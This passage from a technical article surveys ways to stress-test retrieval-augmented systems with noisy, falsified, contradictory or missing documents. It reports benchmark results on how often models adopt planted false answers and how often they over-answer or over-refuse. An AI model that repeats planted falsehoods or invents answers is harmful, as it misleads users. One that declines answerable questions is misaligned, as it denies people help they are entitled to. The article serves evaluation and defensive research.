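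A noise percentage means little without a breakdown by type, as two of their simulated search scenarios also show. Both had 30% gold documents, but the first had 30% falsified documents and the second had 10%, with more low-quality and irrelevant text instead. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8 on the first mixture and 75.2 on the second.

True but unhelpful passages could still mislead a system. One system was asked when Catholic churches were allowed back in England. It had a gold document with the answer, 1850, and a passage about England's break with Rome in 1534, and it answered 1534.

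Llama-3.1-8B's score of 40.6 with 10% falsified documents is weaker evidence of severe harm than Zhang and colleagues take it to be, because almost all of the loss came from a filter they had added that first asks the model whether it needs documents. The model scored 84.1 without the filter, but with it scored only 41.5 even on clean documents. When a defence is in use, the harm from noise should be measured against a clean run with the same defence.

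### Whether retrieval makes individual answers worse

Deliberately constructed noise may exaggerate the problem. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead used the documents that two real retrievers returned from Wikipedia. They call a system robust if it does no worse with retrieval than without it, if adding documents never makes it worse, and if their order makes no difference.

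Let f(q, k, o) be the grade for question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) the grade without documents. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Z is the number of terms in each sum.

No-degradation rate = (1/Z) Σ_q Σ_k Σ_o 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)]

Size robustness = (1/Z) Σ_q Σ_k Σ_o 1[f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller size j]

Order robustness = (1/Z) Σ_q Σ_k (1 − 2σ_o[f(q, k, o)])

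Size robustness leaves out the smallest k because there is no smaller k to compare it with. In the last formula, σ_o is the standard deviation of the grades across orders. It can't exceed 0.5 for grades between 0 and 1, so doubling it gives a score from 0 to 1.

Take four questions in a single order, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Question | No documents | 5 documents | 10 documents | 25 documents |
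|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 12 answers with documents are at least as good as the answer without them. The exceptions are A with 10 documents and C with 25, so the no-degradation rate is 83%. Size robustness covers the eight answers at 10 and 25 documents. The same two fail, which gives 75%. For order robustness, suppose A with 10 documents is wrong in the original order but right in two others. The standard deviation is 0.47 and the score is 0.06, so with right-or-wrong grading, a single disagreement among three orders removes nearly the full point.

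Accuracy is 50% both without documents and with 25, although the reader gets B right only with the documents and C only without them. The metrics capture this change, but they also give D a perfect score even though it is wrong every time, and a reader that never answered correctly would score 100% on all three. The no-degradation rate especially favors readers that know little, since they have few correct answers to lose. If a model can answer half the questions from memory, a no-degradation rate of 86% means it lost 28% of those answers.

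Cao and colleagues asked 11 models 1,500 questions, supplying 5 to 100 documents in the retriever's order, in reverse order or shuffled. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Llama-3.3-70B judge graded the answers against references. Every model scored above 80% on every metric, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy rose with the number of documents. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the retriever's order, while the rest did better with the reverse order, which puts the top-ranked document next to the question.

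Larger models were not consistently more robust, partly because they had more correct answers that retrieval could spoil. Mistral-Large outperformed o3-mini without documents but did worse than o3-mini with them, and retrieval made Mistral-Large's answer worse in about 14% of cases. Cao and colleagues calculate that each model's accuracy would rise by about 12 points if retrieval never made its answers worse.

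They also tried two alternatives to a plain prompt. Adding the model's closed-book answer to the prompt as a draft made all the models more robust but could limit their best accuracy, presumably because they also kept wrong drafts. Having the model select the relevant documents before answering did not improve robustness. Choosing among passages that a good retriever has already ranked as relevant may be no easier than answering from them.

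### The dispute over helpful noise

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues also reported that random passages could raise accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.6% when 14 random passages were placed before the gold document. The paper's headline gain of "up to 35%" is a relative increase, from 18.7% to 25.3% (about 7 percentage points), when 15 random passages were added to prompts with four retrieved documents. The researchers suggested that random text might keep the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, but did not fully explain the effect. Later that year, *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* divided noise into seven types and reported that some were beneficial.

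Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original effect and traced much of it to the test's settings. The prompt asked for at most five tokens, offered "NO-RES" as a way to decline and did not use the chat format the models had learned in training. The software also cut off every answer after 15 tokens. Under these settings, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the gold document alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With the gold document alone, 73.6% of the model's outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores to fill in. The random passages raised the score partly by making this formatting failure less common.

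Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the option to decline. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold document alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. For Llama 2, the new settings raised accuracy with the gold document alone from 60.9% to 81.3%, about ten times the gain once credited to noise. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are side by side:

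| Added to the gold document | Position of the gold document | Reader and settings | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 random passages | Next to the question | Llama 2 7B, original | 56% → 59% |
| 14 random passages | Farthest from the question | Llama 2 7B, original | 56% → 35% |
| 14 distractors | Next to the question | Llama 2 7B, original | 56% → 41% |
| 14 random passages | Next to the question | Llama 2 7B, corrected | 81% → 79% |
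| 1 hard distractor | Average of both orders | Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 75% |

The first three rows are from Cuconasu and colleagues, the fourth is from Mazuryk and colleagues, and the last is from Amiraz and colleagues. Llama 2's gain depended on the added text being random and the gold document being next to the question. It also depended on the model, since Falcon 7B lost accuracy with random passages under the original settings, wherever the gold document was. Models also differ in their sensitivity to position. Zhang and colleagues found that order made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse when the gold document was in the middle.

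The evidence against the claim that adding random passages helps is strong but incomplete. When Mazuryk and colleagues added random passages using a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 76.1% to 78.4%. They tested the corrected settings only with a gold document present, so the 7-point gain on ordinary retrieved documents still needs to be retested under those settings.

Random text may not be harmless either. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how a preceding sentence changes the score a model gives the correct next word. For "The capital of Germany is", an unrelated sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin" by 2.3, while the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. A lower score does not necessarily change the answer, and the five models were older ones without chat training. But blocking about ten components in each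 model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text on four tasks. This suggests that the interference has an identifiable source inside the model.

These 2026 experiments used small or mid-sized open models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions but did not test either as a reader. They leave larger proprietary models and models that reason before answering to future work. The effects may therefore differ in size on the strongest current systems.

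### What to vary, and how to read a flat result

A good test starts with one gold document per question and adds one, four and then ten distractors. A matching run adds random passages of the same length instead. If accuracy falls by the same amount in both runs, the longer prompt is the likely cause. If it falls only when distractors are added, the cause is their content.

The tester needs to vary the rank and similarity of distractors separately. They can draw distractors from the top of the retriever's list, from further down and from the whole collection, then write near misses that match the question except for one detail, such as the product, country or year. They should test each set with the gold document first, in the middle and last. Distractor length also matters, and *MUDDLE* (2026) extends distractors to whole documents with text and images.

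*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) describes realistic retrieval as drawing each document from a mixture of relevant, distracting and random documents. A tester can estimate the proportions by labelling a sample of the system's own search results, instead of picking a round number for the percentage of noise.

If accuracy stays flat as the tester adds distractors, and the confidence interval is narrow, that is good evidence that these distractors do little harm on average to this reader when the gold document is present. The evidence is weaker if the reader could answer most of the questions from memory or if the distractors were too easy. To check their difficulty, the tester can show the reader each distractor alone and count how often the reader gives an answer. The paired table of gains and losses will show whether answers changed in both directions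 and cancelled out in the average.

Steady accuracy when distractors are added beside the gold document also doesn't show how a model will perform when the search misses that document. In *MisleadQA*, the out-of-scope statements misled the models in 0.9% of cases when the gold statement was present and in 29% when it was absent.

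## Injecting wrong and contradictory documents

Unlike a distractor, which doesn't contain the answer, a wrong document, such as the shop's outdated returns page, contains a false one. It may otherwise look like a good document. The reader can avoid the error only if it learned the true answer in training or another document contradicts the false one, so the closed-book run is essential here.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test of this kind, *ClashEval*. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, and changed the answer in each source document by varying amounts. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, it switched to the document's false answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Models were less likely to adopt a false answer if it was far from their own, or if they had given their own answer a high probability.

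Those models are now old, but two papers from October 2026 study the same conflict in newer ones: *RAGStress*, by Yang and colleagues, and the similarly named *RAG-Stress*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues. Both simulate accidental errors, although attackers can also plant false documents.

### Which errors do the most damage

Yang and colleagues started with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that states the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of error at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious):

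- Factual corruption replaces the right answer with one of the wrong options.
- Contradiction injection keeps the right answer but adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure, for example from 100 to 1000, but keeps the letter of the right option.
- Relevance poisoning keeps the right answer and adds two or three off-topic sentences.

One index held all 182,546 documents, each labeled by type of error and severity. In each run, a filter restricted the search to documents with a particular label, and the retriever returned the top five. This avoided the need for a separate index for each kind of error, where differences between the indexes could have affected the results.

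Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions: the 12 corruptions, clean documents, no documents, and an unfiltered search of the whole index. The prompt didn't warn them about errors. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three severities:

| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
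| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Unfiltered mixture | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The models score almost the same with clean documents, partly because each article names the letter of the correct option, so a model only has to copy it. Their scores differ widely when the facts in the documents are corrupted. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without documents, but scored 45 points lower when the documents were false.

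The closed-book score is a better baseline than the clean score for judging this harm. Llama's accuracy fell 71 points from its clean score, the largest drop of the five, but most of that drop came from losing the clean articles, since it could answer only 42% of the questions without documents. Compared with having no documents, false documents lowered accuracy by 53 points for Qwen, the most vulnerable model by this measure, 15 points for Llama and 4 points for Opus.

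Numeric typos had little effect in this test, where the reader could still copy the letter of the right option. But if the shop's page said "300 days", a reader that copied the figure would give a false answer. The format also limits the findings because a reader that must choose A, B, C or D can't point out that a document looks wrong.

"Subtle" factual corruptions used the most tempting wrong option, and "obvious" ones used a clearly worse option, but no model's accuracy differed by more than about 3 points between the two. That seems to conflict with *ClashEval*, where models rejected absurd answers more often. One explanation is that even the worst option in an exam question is meant to be believable, whereas some of the false answers in *ClashEval* were jokes, such as "Miameme" for Miami.

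Among contradictions, moderate ones did the most harm. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with subtle contradictions, 41% with moderate ones and 56% with obvious ones. Three other models showed the same U-shaped pattern, while Opus stayed between 88% and 90%. A plain, confident contradiction may be the most persuasive because a hedged one is easy to dismiss and an exaggerated one looks suspicious. But Claude 3 Haiku wrote every version from an instruction about severity, and nobody checked whether people would rank the results in the same order, so the "moderate" instruction may just have produced more convincing text. Repeating the test with a second editing model would help settle this and show whether the two Claude readers respond differently to errors written by a model from their own family.

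### When true and false documents appear together

In the unfiltered condition, corrupted documents outnumbered clean ones by 12 to 1 in the index and made up about 79% of what the retriever returned, but accuracy stayed between 75% and 95%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a mixed collection is a poor test of the worst case, because models can partly recover when they also see clean evidence.

Only three of the 13 versions of each article replace the right answer, and three more contradict it. The other seven (the clean article, three with typos and three with off-topic sentences) still point to the right option. A collection that is 79% corrupted in this sense may therefore contain far more true answers than false ones. Calling it a simulation of an unaudited knowledge base could falsely reassure a company whose outdated pages all repeat the same old figure.

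*ClashEval* also suggests that models adopt a false answer less often when they see additional documents. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the false one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. But the extra text lowered Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct document from 94% to 84%. An evaluator should therefore test a false document both alone and beside a true one, and report how many documents support each answer.

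### Counting the correct answers that a false document replaces

Accuracy under false documents doesn't distinguish questions the model could have answered correctly by itself from those it would have got wrong anyway. Zhou and colleagues edit one statement in a passage so that it supports a chosen wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as a different city. Their misleading rate covers only the questions the model answered correctly without documents, and is the share of these for which it gives the planted answer when shown the edited passage.

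Let K be the set of questions the model answered correctly closed-book, â_q its answer to question q with the edited passage, a_q the reference answer and w_q the planted wrong answer. As before, 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds:

Misleading rate = (1 / |K|) × Σ_{q in K} 1[â_q matches w_q and does not match a_q]

Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly without documents. The evaluator then plants a false answer in a passage for each question and asks again. On those 70 questions, the model keeps the right answer 47 times, gives the planted answer 14 times, mentions both answers 4 times and gives some other reply 5 times. The misleading rate is 14 / 70 = 20%. If the model also gives the planted answer to 24 of the other 30 questions, the rate stays at 20%, because it counts only questions the model first answered correctly. Without the first run, the evaluator would know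 that the model gave 38 planted answers, but not how many of them replaced correct ones.

Yang and colleagues report a "mislead rate", the share of questions a model gets right with clean documents and wrong with corrupted ones. Their values of 25 to 72% for factual corruption and contradiction are not comparable with misleading rates, because the mislead rate includes questions the model couldn't answer by itself and counts any wrong answer.

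Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems, each under two instructions. The strict instruction makes the documents the main source of truth, even if they "appear mistaken". The soft one lets the model prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the average misleading rates were:

| Systems | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
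| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to search, with live search turned off | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across TriviaQA and two other sets of questions, the strict instruction raised the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The rate rose in every reported comparison, and also on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Two rewordings of the instructions gave similar gaps in two models. *ClashEval* had found an effect in the same direction in GPT-4 with its own strict and loose prompts.

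The third row may reflect training, since rewarding a model for finding answers in search results encourages it to rely on them. But the search models also differ from the others in size and in the models they were built from, and each system's rate covers a different set of questions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The position of the false statement within its passage also mattered. With the strict instruction, the average rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the planted answer was near the end of the passage, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The other two sets had the same order. In a comparison of the same questions across positions in two models, the rate was higher at the end than in the middle by 10.9 points in one model (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 17.7) and 9.6 points in the other (2.5 to 16.7). The difference between the beginning and the middle could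 have been chance, as could all the position differences under the soft instruction. A tester who always puts the error in the last sentence will probably overestimate the harm.

There is good evidence that the edits themselves caused the wrong answers. In a separate audit of 500 questions, two small models gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time when they read the unedited passage. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the main study's edits and passed 88% on every criterion, including fluency and whether the passage supported the planted answer. The other 12% slightly weakened the measured effect of the instructions.

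The instruction effect had the same direction in the main TriviaQA test and the audit, but the exact rates are less dependable. Under the strict instruction, Llama-3-8B had a misleading rate of about 38% in the main test and 64.5% in the audit, which used different questions, shortened passages and a compressed version of the model. An evaluator shouldn't treat either figure as a fixed property of Llama-3-8B.

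### Misleading sources that nobody edited

An edited passage has one false statement and is otherwise normal. Real sources often mislead less obviously, for example by reporting a true figure for the wrong year or presenting an opinion as if it settled a question. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind *RARE*) collects such sources in a dataset called RAGuard. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 related Reddit posts. The model has to decide whether each claim is true or false.

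The team sorted the posts by their effect on GPT-4. They gave it a claim and one post and asked whether, based on the post, it agreed with the claim. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's, misleading if it contradicted PolitiFact's, and unrelated if GPT-4 found no evidence in the post either way. About 11% of the posts were misleading and 16% supporting.

Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 65.0% without documents. With only the misleading posts, they averaged 36.5%, and every model did worse than random guessing. The prompt included a warning that the context might be wrong and an instruction to use their own judgement. The paper's headline figure, an average decrease of 46.5%, is relative and matches the published results only if the smallest model is left out.

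Some of the errors would be easy for a person to spot. One post mentioned an unrelated cost of $300 million, and a model treated it as support for a claim about $300 billion. In another post, the writer asked whether it was normal to be taxed so much, and a model treated the complaint as evidence of a tax rise. In a study of four people judging 64 claims, the two with little political knowledge did better when they read the posts, and the two experts did about equally well with and without them. The sample is too small for a firm comparison with models.

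The large fall is also partly due to how the posts were chosen. A post entered the misleading set because GPT-4 had reached the wrong verdict from it, so other models were likely to do the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed closely with GPT-4's supporting and misleading labels (a kappa of 0.79). GPT-4 was also asked about the post's position, so some misleading posts may argue for a false claim, in which case GPT-4 read them correctly.

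The runs with a real retriever give a better estimate of ordinary harm. Average accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the models received only the post closest to the claim, and by 4.6 points when they received five posts. The retriever returned at least one misleading post for 21% of claims with one post and 45% with five. These accuracy losses are much smaller than 28 points, but retrieval is supposed to help, and here it made all eight models worse on average.

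Like other naturally occurring sources, these posts have no corrected versions for comparison. One practical workaround is to collect errors from the system's own documents, sort them by type, and build edited pairs for the most common types.

### Agents that can search again

The readers in these tests received a fixed set of documents. A search agent, a model that can run its own searches before it answers, can also look for a second source when a document looks doubtful. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested whether agents do this well. It replaced the search tool with a simulator in which another model, Gemma-4-31B, writes a new document for each search.

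The researchers controlled three properties of these documents: whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the text was relevant and whether its claims were true. In each run they changed one property and left the other two intact. At 50% factuality, for example, each search had an even chance of returning a false document. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers are hard to find. Each system could make up to 100 searches per question. GPT-4.1 graded the final answers.

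| Agent | Correct, all documents true | Correct, half false | Correct, all false | Wrong answer, all false | Abstained or ran out of searches, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0% | 55.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81.0% | 68.2% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% | 40.8% | 24.2% | 8.2% | 67.5% |
| Search-R1 | 80.2% | 51.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% |

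With true documents, Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, was about as accurate as GPT-5-mini at medium effort. When every document was false, Search-R1 never abstained and gave a wrong answer nine times out of ten. GPT-5-mini at high effort gave few wrong answers in that condition, mostly because it was still searching when it reached the search limit. It also ran out of searches on 32% of questions when all the documents were true, so false documents weren't the only cause.

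The correct answers in the "all false" column came almost entirely from memory. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini at medium effort was right 60% of the time with only false documents, compared with 66% closed-book (with no search tool). On BrowseComp-Plus, where models could answer almost nothing closed-book, average accuracy across the systems was 0.3%. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without also running them closed-book.

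The run with half the documents false is the fairest test of whether searching again helps. The true documents all drew on the same evidence, while nothing made the false ones agree with one another, so an agent could look for the answer that kept recurring. Real errors are often harder to detect this way. If several websites copy the same outdated page, the agent will keep finding the same false answer.

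False documents were also harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent for searching scientific papers, abstained on 38% of questions when the documents were irrelevant and on 15% when they were relevant but false.

The results on trustworthiness are harder to interpret. Search-R1's accuracy hardly changed when the documents appeared to come from known fake-news sites, which suggests that it did not use the source to judge them. But the documents were still true, so this did not lower its accuracy. The experiment never combined a doubtful source with a false claim, where using the source would help most.

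Rousseau and colleagues propose a reliability-aware score that gives credit for caution. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong or badly formatted one scores 0. An agent that abstains or runs out of searches scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that looked trustworthy, multiplied by the share that were relevant and the share that were true. If all the documents are false, ρ is 0 and an agent that doesn't answer scores 1. GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 across the three worst conditions while answering only 27% of questions correctly. An agent that never answered would have scored 1. The score is informative only alongside the separate rates of correct, wrong and missing answers.

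Each search returned only one simulated document, so an agent never had to compare several results. When annotators checked a small sample, they found errors in 13 of 69 judgements of documents meant to be true, so even the clean runs probably contained some false information.

### Whether repeating a false document is a failure

Zhou and colleagues' strict instruction tells the model to rely on the documents even if they look wrong. A model that repeats a planted error has followed this instruction, so it may seem unfair to count the error against it. Many companies want this behaviour. If the shop recently shortened its limit from 60 days to 30 and the model learned the old limit in training, the model should use the limit on the page.

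This objection is right about what the model should do in such cases, but the customer who receives a false answer is misled either way. Compliance and truth therefore need separate scores, as groundedness and correctness do. Suppose the instruction is to answer from the documents, the page says 60 days and the true limit is 30:

| Reply | Follows the instruction | True |
|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | Yes | No |
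| "30 days", from memory | No | Yes |
| "The returns page gives 60 days, but it may be out of date" | Yes | Makes no false claim about the limit |
| "90 days" | No | No |

With both scores, the evaluator can tell what needs fixing. If replies are compliant but false, the company should correct its documents or change the instruction. If replies are neither compliant nor true, the problem is in the reader model.

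Scoring truth and compliance separately also changes how the misleading rates look. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer to only about 20% of the TriviaQA questions it had known. That is a fairly good result for truth but a poor one for compliance, unless other passages in the prompt still supported the right answer. A company that needs its assistant to follow its price list should worry about the 80% of questions where the model did not give the planted answer.

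The value of a strict instruction depends on whether the documents or the model's memory is wrong more often. A test with only false documents can't measure this, because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues therefore also included cases where the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong. GPT-4o adopted the correct answer in 90% of these cases and kept its own in 4%.

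They also tried a simple rule for choosing between the two sources, which kept the closed-book answer when the model's confidence in it ranked higher than its confidence in the answer with the document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it wrongly ignored correct documents more often (8.5%, up from 2.1%). The test contained far more false documents than most collections do, so the rule could do more harm than good where documents are usually right.

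In the 500-question audit by Zhou and colleagues, the strict instruction made the two small models clearly more likely to adopt planted answers, by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It did not measurably help them find the right answer in a clean document. On questions they had got wrong closed-book, their success rate changed by −2.1 and +0.1 points, and both changes could be chance. These were trivia questions, though, and a model's memory of trivia may well be more accurate than a faulty passage. A shop's returns policy is not a well-known fact, and the model's memory of it is more likely to be out of date.

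Most of these tests don't allow what may be the most useful reply, which is that the page gives 60 days while another source gives 30. Yang and colleagues accept only a letter, Zhou and colleagues ask for a short phrase without explanation, and Zeng and colleagues accept only "true" or "false". To reward a reply that reports the conflict, an evaluator has to allow open-ended answers and use a judge that can distinguish reporting a false figure from endorsing it.

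## Removing the answer and scoring abstention

When the search misses the shop's returns page, the reader has no false figure to repeat, but it can still invent one. To test this, an evaluator gives the reader documents that don't contain the answer and counts how often it declines to answer, as RGB's negative-rejection test did in 2023. The count is of little use unless the answer really is missing and the same reader answers when the documents contain it.

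### Building a missing-answer test

| Method | In the shoe example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the gold document | Take the returns page out of the collection | Another page may also give the limit |
| Replace it with a distractor | Swap the returns page for the page on gift cards | The new page may look out of place |
| Ask an out-of-scope question | Ask about shoe repairs, which no page covers | The question may have nothing in common with the documents |
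| Keep a real retriever's misses | Use the questions for which the search didn't find the returns page | Other retrieved pages may contain the answer |

The first three methods can leave clues that give the label away. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) measured how well such clues alone separate sufficient from insufficient evidence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one dataset, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the number of the question's words that appeared in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about that passage. An out-of-scope question should therefore be closely related to the passage but not answered by it, such as how long the customer has to return a gift card. CRUMQs, a 2025 method,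 is designed to generate unanswerable questions that require several facts and can't be solved by a shortcut.

Replacing a document keeps the number of passages the same, but the distractor often shares fewer words with the question. On HotpotQA, predicting the label from this word overlap alone scored 0.941. The score fell to 0.510 after the researchers added the same 20 passages to both versions, but a classifier given only the passages still scored 0.743. Evaluators can run the same check on their own tests. If a program that isn't given the question can predict the label, a reader may be able to as well.

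Systems can also answer correctly after the gold passages are deleted. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng et al., 2026) removed the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets and tested two search agents. The agents still answered 10.5% and 9.0% of all the questions correctly, and 18.0% and 15.8% of those from HotpotQA. They may have learned those answers in training or found them in other passages. Training is a likely source, since the same model answered about 60% of a larger HotpotQA sample without documents. These correct answers need their own category, because they are neither made up nor evidence that the system noticed the passages were missing.

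The agent that wrote exact keyword queries declined to answer more often than the one with a conventional search tool (82.8% against 76.7%) and gave fewer wrong answers (8.3% against 12.8%). The researchers suggest that repeated failed keyword searches are a clearer sign of missing evidence than a list of loosely related passages. But an agent that was simply more cautious would show the same pattern, so the comparison also needs the number of answerable questions each agent declined.

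### Two error rates

A reader can answer when the documents are insufficient, or decline when they are sufficient. Evaluators need a rate for each:

Over-answering rate = insufficient cases answered / all insufficient cases

Over-refusal rate = sufficient cases declined / all sufficient cases

A test with only unanswerable questions measures just the first, and would give full marks to a reader that always declines.

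In September 2026, Chen and colleagues measured both rates for 12 readers on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases. The prompt told the readers to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and declined up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. These are five of the 12:

| Reader | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases declined | Difference in refusal rates |
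|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 16.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% | 27.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 39.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 points |

The last column is how much more often the reader declined insufficient cases than sufficient ones. A reader that ignored the evidence would score about zero, however cautious it was. Qwen3-0.6B over-answered less than Qwen3-8B, but many of its refusals were indiscriminate. All 12 readers were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Over-answering in this test also includes correct answers from memory, which break the instruction but don't mislead anyone.

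*MARO* shows why some replies need a third category besides answer and refusal. On 100 questions about Korean policy reports, an ordinary RAG system declined the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. A system with five cooperating agents tended to hedge, admitting that evidence was missing and then offering related or speculative information. Scoring a hedge as a refusal or an answer misses either the speculation or the warning. The test had only 10 unanswerable questions, too few to show how common this behaviour is.

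Two other benchmarks examine the same trade-off, according to *MARO*. UAEval4RAG scores answerable and unanswerable requests together and shows that the choice of retriever and other components affects the balance between performance on the two. RefusalBench found that models answering from documents are often overconfident or overcautious.

Refusal gets harder when it is one requirement among many. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, took real queries from company logs in China and added an average of eight requirements to each, on things such as format, tone and citations. In 227 cases the documents didn't contain enough to answer. Models correctly declined between 6.6% (Qwen3-30B-Instruct) and 42.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) of these. Explicit rules for handling evidence made a significant difference to refusals in only 2 of the 13 models, although the queries with the rules were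 different from those without. The researchers constructed 215 of the 227 gaps, so the figures don't show how often such gaps arise in practice.

### Sufficient context and its labeller

Calculating both error rates requires knowing which cases have sufficient context, and few evaluators can label thousands of retrieved sets by hand. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that a language model can apply. A question has sufficient context if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in that context. A plausible answer must be the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true.

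The shop's outdated page is therefore sufficient by itself, because it supports an answer of 60 days. A page that gives 30 days for full-price shoes and 14 days for sale shoes is also sufficient, because it answers both readings of the customer's question. Two undated pages that give 30 and 60 days are insufficient, because nothing in them shows which limit applies. The reader may combine facts from several documents but may not assume a connection that none of them states.

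The labeller is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is given the question and the documents but not the reference answer or the reader's reply. Its prompt tells it to list and answer the smaller questions involved, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. It then writes an explanation and gives a label of 1 (sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). The prompt's one worked example asks when the publisher of a railway-safety booklet ceased to exist. According to the documents, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated until 2001, so the label is 1.

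On 115 difficult examples with human labels, the labeller was right 93% of the time (95% confidence interval about 87 to 96%), with four false positives and four false negatives. Checking whether the documents contained the reference answer gave the right label 81% of the time.

That accuracy may not hold for questions that require several facts. The labeller marked 55.4% of the MuSiQue cases as insufficient, though all of them came from the dataset's "answerable" subset and included supporting passages. GPT-4o correctly answered 61% of the cases labelled insufficient. Memory and lucky guesses may explain some of these correct answers, but labelling errors may too, and none of the 115 checked examples came from MuSiQue.

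The results on those 115 examples are few but don't depend on the labeller:

| Reader | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

In the remaining cases, the reader was correct. Claude made the fewest errors when the documents were sufficient but gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4o when they weren't. Each condition had only about 50 to 60 examples, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful.

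Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report a much larger effect in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post on the same research. Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Chen and colleagues repeat these figures without naming the model, which makes them look like a general result.

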